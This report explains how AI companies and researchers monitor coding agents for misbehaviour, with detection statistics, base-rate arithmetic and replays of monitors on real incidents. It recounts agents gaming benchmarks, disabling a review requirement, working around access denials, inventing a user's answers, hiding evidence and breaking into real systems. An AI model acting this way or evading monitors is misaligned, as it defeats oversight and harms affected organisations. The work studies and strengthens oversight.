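The Commit0 benchmark removes code from software libraries and asks agents to rewrite it. The map for a model called MiniMax-M2.5 had a red cluster of commands that searched the project's history, which still contained the original code. The model had been copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runs took almost four times as long. Four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others two fewer each, and chance could account for some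 of the smaller losses.

Hodoscope also found the SWE-bench exploit in another model's runs. It found several kinds of cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear example.

| Benchmark | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
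| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |

On Commit0, even a reviewer reading actions at random would have found the copying after about six. Recognizing that the copying was cheating was harder, and the table does not measure that.

Reviewers can add what they find to a prompted monitor's instructions. Adding six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered the AUC of a stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.97 to 0.93. GPT-5.4-mini's sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate also fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. Similarly, the monitors that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code became better at spotting it but missed more specification gaming.

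Hodoscope's users have to choose which groups to compare, and if every group cheats in the same way, the differences largely cancel out. A single agent's misbehaviour may be too rare to form a cluster. Most importantly, a red area may only mean that one model tends to debug differently, so a person has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. The tool ranks actions for review instead of classifying them, so it has no miss rate that a developer could use to judge how much misbehaviour remains undiscovered.

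## Monitoring coding agents inside AI companies

AI companies now run prompted monitors on the coding agents their employees use. These agents can access some company systems, read the code and documentation behind safeguards, and in some cases try to alter the safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor it had been running on its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor is offline, so it reviews transcripts after the agents have acted.

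IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring works. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people. The highest severity level is for rare and serious misbehaviour, such as an agent coherently scheming against the company.

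In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It then settled on an approach that the rules allowed. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged these workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less common but did not end them.

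Over the five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of transcripts. No real session triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from employees testing the system.

### What a thousand alerts imply

If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 100 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 transcripts. It raised about 45 of these alerts a week, which one or two people could handle if each alert took an hour to investigate.

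Even if every one of these alerts was false, the false-positive rate at this severity was at most 0.01%. By comparison, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 3,300 false alarms a day across the 50 million transcripts. OpenAI's monitor therefore avoids the alert load that overwhelmed nurses at Michigan. But any monitor that rarely raises an alarm will have a low false-positive rate, so the low rate is little evidence that the monitor works unless its sensitivity is also known.

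The number of alerts also does not measure how common misbehaviour is. Suppose the monitor read 50 million transcripts, half the alerts came from tests, and half of the rest were correct. The monitor would then have found 250 real cases. The table shows the total number of real cases this would imply at different monitor sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Real cases | Missed cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
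| 90% | about 280 | about 30 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1 in 20,000 |

All three rows fit the published counts equally well.

The absence of alerts at the highest severity has the same limitation. By the zero-failure rule, no such alerts in 50 million transcripts means the true rate of alerts is probably below about 1 in 17 million. A sample of that size would then contain fewer than about three cases of scheming if the monitor caught every case, but it could contain 30 if the monitor caught only one in ten. The rule also requires transcripts to be independent, but copies of the same model share tendencies. A model that schemes only in rare circumstances could have a clean record until those circumstances arise, then scheme in many sessions at once.

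OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real use. Its latest monitor got a perfect score in a staged test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company said this test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several ways.

### Agreement with employees

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with reports from its employees. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found further incidents that they might not have noticed. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that this comparison reveals little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

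A made-up example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, obviously in 20 and covertly in 80. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases. The monitor flags all 20 obvious cases but only five of the covert ones. It has flagged everything the employees reported plus 15 cases they did not, as OpenAI described, but its sensitivity is only 25%.

Ecologists use a similar comparison to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see what share of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the second catch contains half the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. This works only if marked fish are as easy to catch the second time as unmarked ones. Misbehaviour an employee has noticed is probably much easier for a monitor to detect than misbehaviour nobody has noticed.

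More reports would also make the evidence stronger. If employees had reported 10 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its sensitivity to cases of that kind could still be as low as 74%. If it had flagged all of 300 reported cases, the lower limit would be 99%.

In mammography, cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) eventually reveal much of what screening missed. Some sabotage by an AI agent would also come to light, for example if it broke a product. But an agent that slightly weakened a safety experiment might leave a plausible result that nobody had reason to question.

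### Filters after the first alarm

GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic positives, which are transcripts built to contain the kinds of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about offline monitoring of its internal agents. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag the synthetic transcripts, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it.

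For a dangerous transcript to be caught, the system has to read it, the monitor has to flag it, the filter has to keep it and a reviewer has to recognize it. The share that gets through all four stages is

overall sensitivity = coverage × monitor's sensitivity × share the filter keeps × share reviewers recognize

where each term after the first is measured on the dangerous transcripts that reached that stage. If the system reads half of all transcripts, the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones, the filter keeps 60% of those and reviewers recognize 80%, the company catches 22%. A test of the monitor alone would give a score of 90%.

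*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compiles Anthropic's figures on its monitoring. Anthropic's offline monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automated filtering and summarizing, people review about 50 of these, or 0.05%.

Anthropic could not just remove the filter, because reading 100,000 transcripts a week at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. But the number of dangerous transcripts that reach reviewers depends heavily on how good the filter is. If 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts were truly dangerous, a filter that kept half of those 20 would send reviewers 10 a week, while one that chose transcripts at random would send them a dangerous one about once every two years.

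Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at either company. OpenAI's 45 moderate alerts a week are close to Anthropic's 50 reviews. This may be a coincidence, or both numbers may depend more on how much people can read than on how often agents misbehave.

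Reviewers also need time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run wasn't stopped for another two and a half hours. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript's creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing human review. At 50 a week, reviewers would take about two years to clear the backlog. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown they could work fast enough.

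### Transcripts that no monitor reads

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. In a sample of 50 million transcripts, that could be up to 50,000. The unmonitored transcripts may also differ from the rest, because an agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would have a reason to work in those setups. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have since launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

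Anthropic's coverage varies much more. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists what share of each kind of internal traffic the company's monitors read as of that summer.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
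| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Checking a random sample of tool calls can catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If each call has an independent 25% chance of being checked, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten harmful calls will be checked. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance of checking at least one of a hundred harmful calls is only 18%, and even a perfect monitor would almost certainly miss a single harmful call because that call would probably not be in the sample.

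Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had gaps in coverage and could be disabled in simple ways. Early in 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

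### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

A company's alert count depends on how sensitive its monitor is, which no one outside the company can check. In 2026, the research organization Transluce estimated how often coding agents misbehave by having a language model judge 8,600 real sessions. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions by open-source developers.

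The researchers looked for two kinds of behaviour. One was weakening oversight, such as skipping a required review or disabling a test without the user's permission. In one session, an agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its changes into a project's main code. It switched off the requirement, merged the changes, and switched the requirement back on. The other was overselling, which means describing the work to the user more favourably than the transcript supports. One agent was supposed to interview the user about a product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

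Claude Fable used examples to draft detailed instructions for the judge, Claude Opus 5, and the researchers revised them by hand. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases it rated severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of their own labels. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. As a final check, GPT-5.6 Sol argued the agent's side in every severe case and decided whether the verdict should stand.

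In the public sessions, 1.9% contained severe weakening of oversight and 1.8% contained severe overselling. Because these rates are low, the second model's check was important. If the judge had wrongly labeled just 1% of non-severe sessions as severe, about half of the reported cases would have been mistakes. But the check could only remove severe labels, not add cases the judge had missed. The researchers also found it hard to detect omissions, such as an agent never running a required review, because this involves checking the entire transcript. The true rates, by the same definitions, could therefore be higher.

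Almost half of the severe cases of weakened oversight came from one user. If the dataset had about 6,000 independent sessions, sampling error would put the rate between about 1.6% and 2.2%. But leaving out that user would lower the rate to about 1%, unless they contributed a large share of all sessions. Sessions by the same user share a project, instructions and habits, so they contain much less information than the same number of sessions by different people.

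That user's instructions included explicit rules for reviewing code, which may explain why agents broke so many. Many other sessions had no review or test for an agent to weaken, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9%. That higher rate would be a better guide for a company that requires checks on all its code.

### Why the rates differ

The published rates range from 19,000 per million to less than one.

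| Measure | Cases per million |
|---|---|
| Severe weakening of oversight in public sessions (Transluce) | 19,000 |
| Transcripts flagged by Anthropic's first-stage monitors | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitor | 10 to 100 |
| Transcripts reviewed by people at Anthropic | 0.5 to 1 |

Much of this range comes from differences in what each organization counts. An agent that disables a test breaks a rule of the project, and Transluce can call that severe if the untested code reaches users. OpenAI's monitor looks for threats to the company as well as departures from the user's wishes, so it might rate the same action as low severity. The published counts would then leave it out, because they include only alerts of moderate severity or higher. The 2,000-fold gap between the two Anthropic figures comes entirely from the filter.

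The populations also differ. The open-source developers used a variety of models and wrote their own instructions, whereas OpenAI's employees use its own models, and the company rewrites its instructions when the monitor finds a problem. The units being counted may differ too, since a long public session gives an agent many chances to misbehave, while one task at OpenAI might produce several short transcripts that count separately. OpenAI's monitor may also miss more misbehavior. The published figures are not detailed enough to show how much each explanation contributes.

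If the earlier example monitor had 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, 66% of its alerts would be correct at Transluce's rate of 1.9%, but only 1% would be correct at 0.01%, the highest rate of moderate alerts consistent with OpenAI's counts. A company that used Transluce's rate to plan its review team could badly misjudge what share of its alerts would be false.

### Replacing the monitored model

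A base rate measured inside one company can also go out of date quickly, because the company keeps replacing the model its agents run on. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. A five-month record like the one it published in March could now cover three models.

Each model replacement can change how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found that on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's request more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to misbehave less often. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

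If false alarms are rare, the number of flags is roughly the number of tasks × the base rate of misbehavior × the monitor's sensitivity. The number of flags can therefore halve because the new model misbehaves half as often, or because the monitor catches half as large a share of its misbehavior. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Per 10,000 tasks | Misbehaviour | Sensitivity | Flags | Misses |
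|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| New model behaves better | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| New model is harder to monitor | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

The last two rows have the same number of flags, but the new model causes half as many misses in one and three times as many in the other.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions in OpenAI's evaluations. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, although Forkast says a monitor given only the agent's actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. The better behaviour is probably real, and OpenAI's monitor uses actions as well as reasoning. But Forkast also reports that Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognized it was being tested in 41% of samples at high reasoning effort. If Astra also recognized some of the simulated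 tasks as tests, it may have behaved better in them than it would in ordinary work.

In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if later models showed far less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Fewer flags could still reflect better behaviour, but a company needs separate evidence that its monitor catches misbehaviour before drawing that conclusion.

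A new model can also cause the other two kinds of shift. If it writes shorter reasoning or uses different tools, its transcripts will differ from earlier ones, which is an input shift. It may also cause a concept shift. For example, the monitor may have caught many cases because agents wrote that they were about to get around a restriction. If the new model does the same thing without writing down its plan, the monitor has to recognize it from the commands alone, and the absence of a suspicious sentence is no longer a sign that the agent is following the rules.

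The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to solve problems this way grows with improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. A company could therefore make its monitor somewhat less sensitive just by building a more capable model, even if it never trained the model to hide anything.

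Synthetic positives made from an old model's transcripts would not reveal such a loss, because the monitor would score as well on them as before. Companies also upgrade their monitors, sometimes to a model closely related to the agents. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may then share the agents' blind spots, or even collude with them. If a company changes the agent and the monitor at once, it cannot tell which change affected the number of flags. It could separate the two effects by running the old and new monitors on the same transcripts for a while, as four health systems did with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model.

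*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outside findings about internal monitoring may go out of date quickly for the same reason, since companies keep changing the monitoring along with the agents. Thorough assessments can also be slow and expensive. When METR and Redwood Research examined an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000.

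## Anthropic's monitors replayed on real incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It found that its AI model, Claude, had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic later ran its monitors on the transcripts to see which monitors would have raised an alarm. Most tests of AI monitors use misbehaviour that evaluators wrote or provoked. Nobody planned the misbehaviour in these transcripts, but there are very few transcripts.

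### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, three of which the company had disclosed in July. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. These exercises measure how well a model can hack by having it break into a target on a fictional network and retrieve secret information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. None of the prompts listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack.

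| Model | Runs | How the model's reasoning described the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | 1 | Part of a simulated internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines belonging to the exercise |

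A monitor had to distinguish an attack on a real company from an attack on a fictional one, in a transcript where the model had been told to attack something. It did not also have to overcome deliberate evasion, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

### What each monitor flagged

Anthropic tested three kinds of monitor on the first three incidents. It left out the Opus 4.6 incident, which it had found only recently.

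The offline monitor is a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter. Anthropic uses it mainly to catch sabotage, but also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks most actions before the agent carries them out and denies those that match a rule. The cyber classifiers stop users of Anthropic's released models from getting help with hacking.

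| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | about 1% of actions | about 50% of actions during the attack | flagged, no rate given |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Cyber classifiers | more than 40% of turns | more than 40% of turns | more than 40% of turns |

Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two. The auto-mode classifier would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents, and the cyber classifiers would have stopped all three.

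These percentages measure the share of actions flagged within a run, not the share of dangerous runs detected, so they are not sensitivities. The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions, so if the 1% covers the whole run, the offline monitor raised about 19 flags. That would be enough to justify an alarm if ordinary exercises produced no flags, but it would not help identify the incident if they produced just as many. The replay covered only the incidents, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

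### Reasoning that misled the monitor

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and the offline monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic withheld the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The model's reasoning during the incident poorly reflected the evidence in front of it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized a sign that the system was real in only 1% of its actions. A monitor that reads the whole transcript also reads the model's explanations, so it too can wrongly conclude that the system is simulated.

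People at Anthropic made a similar mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. If the offline monitor had flagged Mythos 5, a reviewer reading the same reasoning might have dismissed the flag. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes made this kind of error with faulty training environments, dismissing correct flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer.

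Always withholding the reasoning would not solve the problem. In the incident with the internal research model, the offline monitor raised a flag only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor did not flag the commands or their results, perhaps because these did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raised a flag. That would have caught all three incidents, but people would also have to deal with false alarms from both versions.

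Withholding the reasoning might also cause many false alarms on exercises that stay within bounds, because a legitimate hacking exercise looks like a crime if the reader cannot see the explanation for it. Part of the rise from 1% to 50% may therefore amount to a lower threshold for flagging, like the effect of asking monitors for evidence in AutoMonitor-Bench. To find out, Anthropic would have to run both versions on exercises in which nothing went wrong. The company says it will make the offline monitor more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it has added another offline classifier to monitor its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

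### Classifiers that flag the exercise itself

The cyber classifiers did best in the replay, but mainly because they flag hacking of any kind. They flagged each transcript within its first 7,000 tokens, while processing instructions that describe an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before the models reached the internet. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

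Such a classifier would have a sensitivity close to 100% for intrusions like these, but it would also end nearly every exercise in which the model attacks only its assigned target. Using it would be no better than cancelling the exercises. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs, six of which were part of an incident. If the classifiers had ended every run, about one stop in 23,500 would have prevented an intrusion. The same classifiers can be very useful for monitoring ordinary customers, few of whom ask for an attack.

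Anthropic does not use the cyber classifiers or the auto-mode classifier in cybersecurity exercises because they flag too much there. It relied instead on the exercises being sealed off from the internet, and later acknowledged that it had largely depended on this one layer of defense. Uber suppressed emergency braking in its test cars for a similar reason and relied on the operator to intervene.

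The auto-mode classifier's results are harder to interpret. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions before it found the real company. If the classifier would have blocked 55% of actions across that whole run, at least three quarters of the blocked actions were part of the assigned exercise. The classifier is also instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, which is meant to prevent false alarms but probably caused misses. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, and Anthropic suggests the instruction is why, since that run looked unusually like a normal exercise.

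After three denials in a row, the classifier asks the user whether to go ahead. If each action had an independent chance p of being denied, the average number of actions before three denials in a row would be

(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the internal research model, whose entire run had 1,329 actions. Real denials are not independent, because a model often retries an action the classifier has just denied. The question might therefore appear sooner, but it helps only if somebody is there to answer it, and the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

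A replay also cannot show what the models would have done after a denial. To estimate this, Anthropic restarted the models from the points where the classifier would have denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, and the internal research model rarely continued. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier denied again. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests and does not know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

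### A monitor built after the incidents

In August, Anthropic deployed a real-time classifier to detect models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it raises an alarm, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors "reliably catch these behaviors", but gives no detection rate.

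The replay is not an independent test, because Anthropic built the monitors in response to the July incidents and already knew what they had to catch. Even if Anthropic had built them without knowing about the incidents, catching three out of three would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%.

The design is a better reason for optimism than the replay, because whether an exercise has reached the internet does not depend on what the model believes or writes. Internet access should be rare enough in exercises meant to be sealed that a monitor can flag every case without many false alarms. But this signal is useless in exercises that need internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed access when it tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment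 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The replay did not include those runs.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The July search, which AI agents ran automatically, missed one of the four incidents because it never examined a set of transcripts from exercises that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the missed incident, which involved Opus 4.6, among them.

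Anthropic then ran a much wider, two-stage search through about 481 million transcripts from its hacking tests, many other evaluations, training environments and other sources.

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%).
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts for incidents.

The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each run produced one transcript, the rate is seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

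The scan made the search about 52 times smaller, but it still left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. If Claude wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have 92,000 false alarms to check. Reducing that to 100 would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 92,000. The scan also limited what the search could find, because Claude never read the other 98% of the transcripts.

Serious misbehaviour was far more common in tests that made it likely. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, with an automated auditor that tried to draw out misbehaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The last column of the table shows the precision of the earlier example monitor (99% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate) at each base rate. The sources define serious misbehaviour somewhat differently, but this matters little because the rates differ so much.

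| Cases | Share with serious misbehaviour | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation | 82% | 99.8% |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests | 21% (9 of 43) | 96% |
| Runs in Anthropic's July search | 1 in 23,500 (6 of 141,006) | 1 in 240 |
| Transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 69 million (7 of 481 million) | 1 in 700,000 |

Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found any others. By the same calculation as before, finding four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the wider search, so it could have noticed and corrected a search that missed them.

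The search and the replay may also share a blind spot, because Claude helped find the incidents and the offline monitor is a Claude model. Any incident that Claude tends not to recognize would probably be missing from the search results, and so from the cases Anthropic used to test the monitor.

### From action to detection

In October, Anthropic reported more cases of Claude misbehaving on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. The new cases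 are therefore consistent with the wider search, which ruled out only incidents of similar or greater severity.

One such action went unnoticed for more than two months. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

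| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | about seven months |
| Earliest of the incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | about three months |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 72 days |

Anthropic almost always reviews its internal coding agents' activity within a week. The delays here were much longer because, as the company explained, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The July incidents might have gone unnoticed for even longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. The table also leaves out any events that nobody has found yet.

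When an alarm comes late, a model can repeat the incident. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and in one it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other copies of the model had left behind. An alarm after the first run might have prevented some of the others.

The affected organizations were not a dependable backup. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Automated defenses limited the harm in two cases. A public software registry removed a malicious package within about an hour of Mythos 5 uploading it, and the police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. But neither defense alerted Anthropic to what its model had done.

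The false tip would also have been hard for the new classifier to catch. Claude was supposed to be using real websites, so internet access was not a warning sign. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only checked Claude's actions against that list could have let the tip through. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

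### METR's investigation

Anthropic built the monitors, chose the transcripts and judged the results itself. It published several unfavorable results, including the offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot rerun the whole test, but they can try their own monitors on the Mythos 5 incident because Anthropic released that transcript. The replay also did not measure how many transcripts the offline system checks in practice, or whether people would have acted on the flags.

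METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with its investigators. As of November 23, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no results from the investigation.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the offline monitoring and the company's own evaluations of it in an appendix to its section on misalignment. METR published a review of that section in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR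 did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who work from a company's report can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but they cannot discover that a monitor misses something the company never tested. Two days after the review, METR published the results of a more direct test at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

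## How to validate a monitor of AI misbehaviour before relying on it

Before relying on a monitor, a company needs to know how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, how often it flags harmless work, whether people act correctly on its alarms, and whether earlier answers to these questions still hold. No single test answers all four questions, so the table lists six tests, roughly in the order a company could run them.

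| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic positives | Whether the monitor flags failures that evaluators already know about | Its sensitivity to real misbehaviour |
| Replay on real incidents kept out of development | Whether it flags misbehaviour that nobody scripted | A precise sensitivity, because there are few incidents |
| Silent trial on live traffic | False alarms and alert load | Misses |
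| Random audit of unflagged cases | Misses that are fairly common | Misses of very rare harms |
| Synthetic positives in the live review queue | Losses at every stage, including human review | Whether real cases would fare the same |
| Re-testing after a change | Whether the earlier results still hold | Anything the original tests could not |

### Synthetic positives

Evaluators can construct transcripts of known failures and count how many the monitor flags. Anthropic did this for reward hacks, in which a model in training gets a high score without doing the task properly. Its monitor reliably detected about 90% of the known hacks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

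Failing such a test is strong evidence against a monitor. If it misses an agent openly deleting backups in a test, it will probably miss the same thing in deployment. Passing is weaker evidence that the monitor works, because the constructed cases may be easier to recognize than real ones. Evaluators often instruct an agent to misbehave, then remove the instruction before the monitor reads the transcript. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that agents given a "side task" in this way tend to use that phrase in their reasoning, and that monitors often quoted it when explaining why they had flagged the transcript. The phrase is an artefact of the test, like the unfamiliar addresses in the DARPA traffic.

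Evaluators can look for artefacts by running a crude classifier, such as one that only counts words, on the synthetic transcripts of misbehaviour and on harmless transcripts made in the same way. If the classifier separates the two sets well, the monitor may be relying on the same superficial clues.

Test cases remain unrealistic even after evaluators remove the artefacts they know about, because the transcripts still come from a test environment, involve an agent acting on unusual instructions, and cover only harms that the evaluators thought of. In November 2026, Griffin and colleagues found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they made the test cases. They concluded that evaluators should give readers an explicit argument for why results on their test cases are evidence about deployment.

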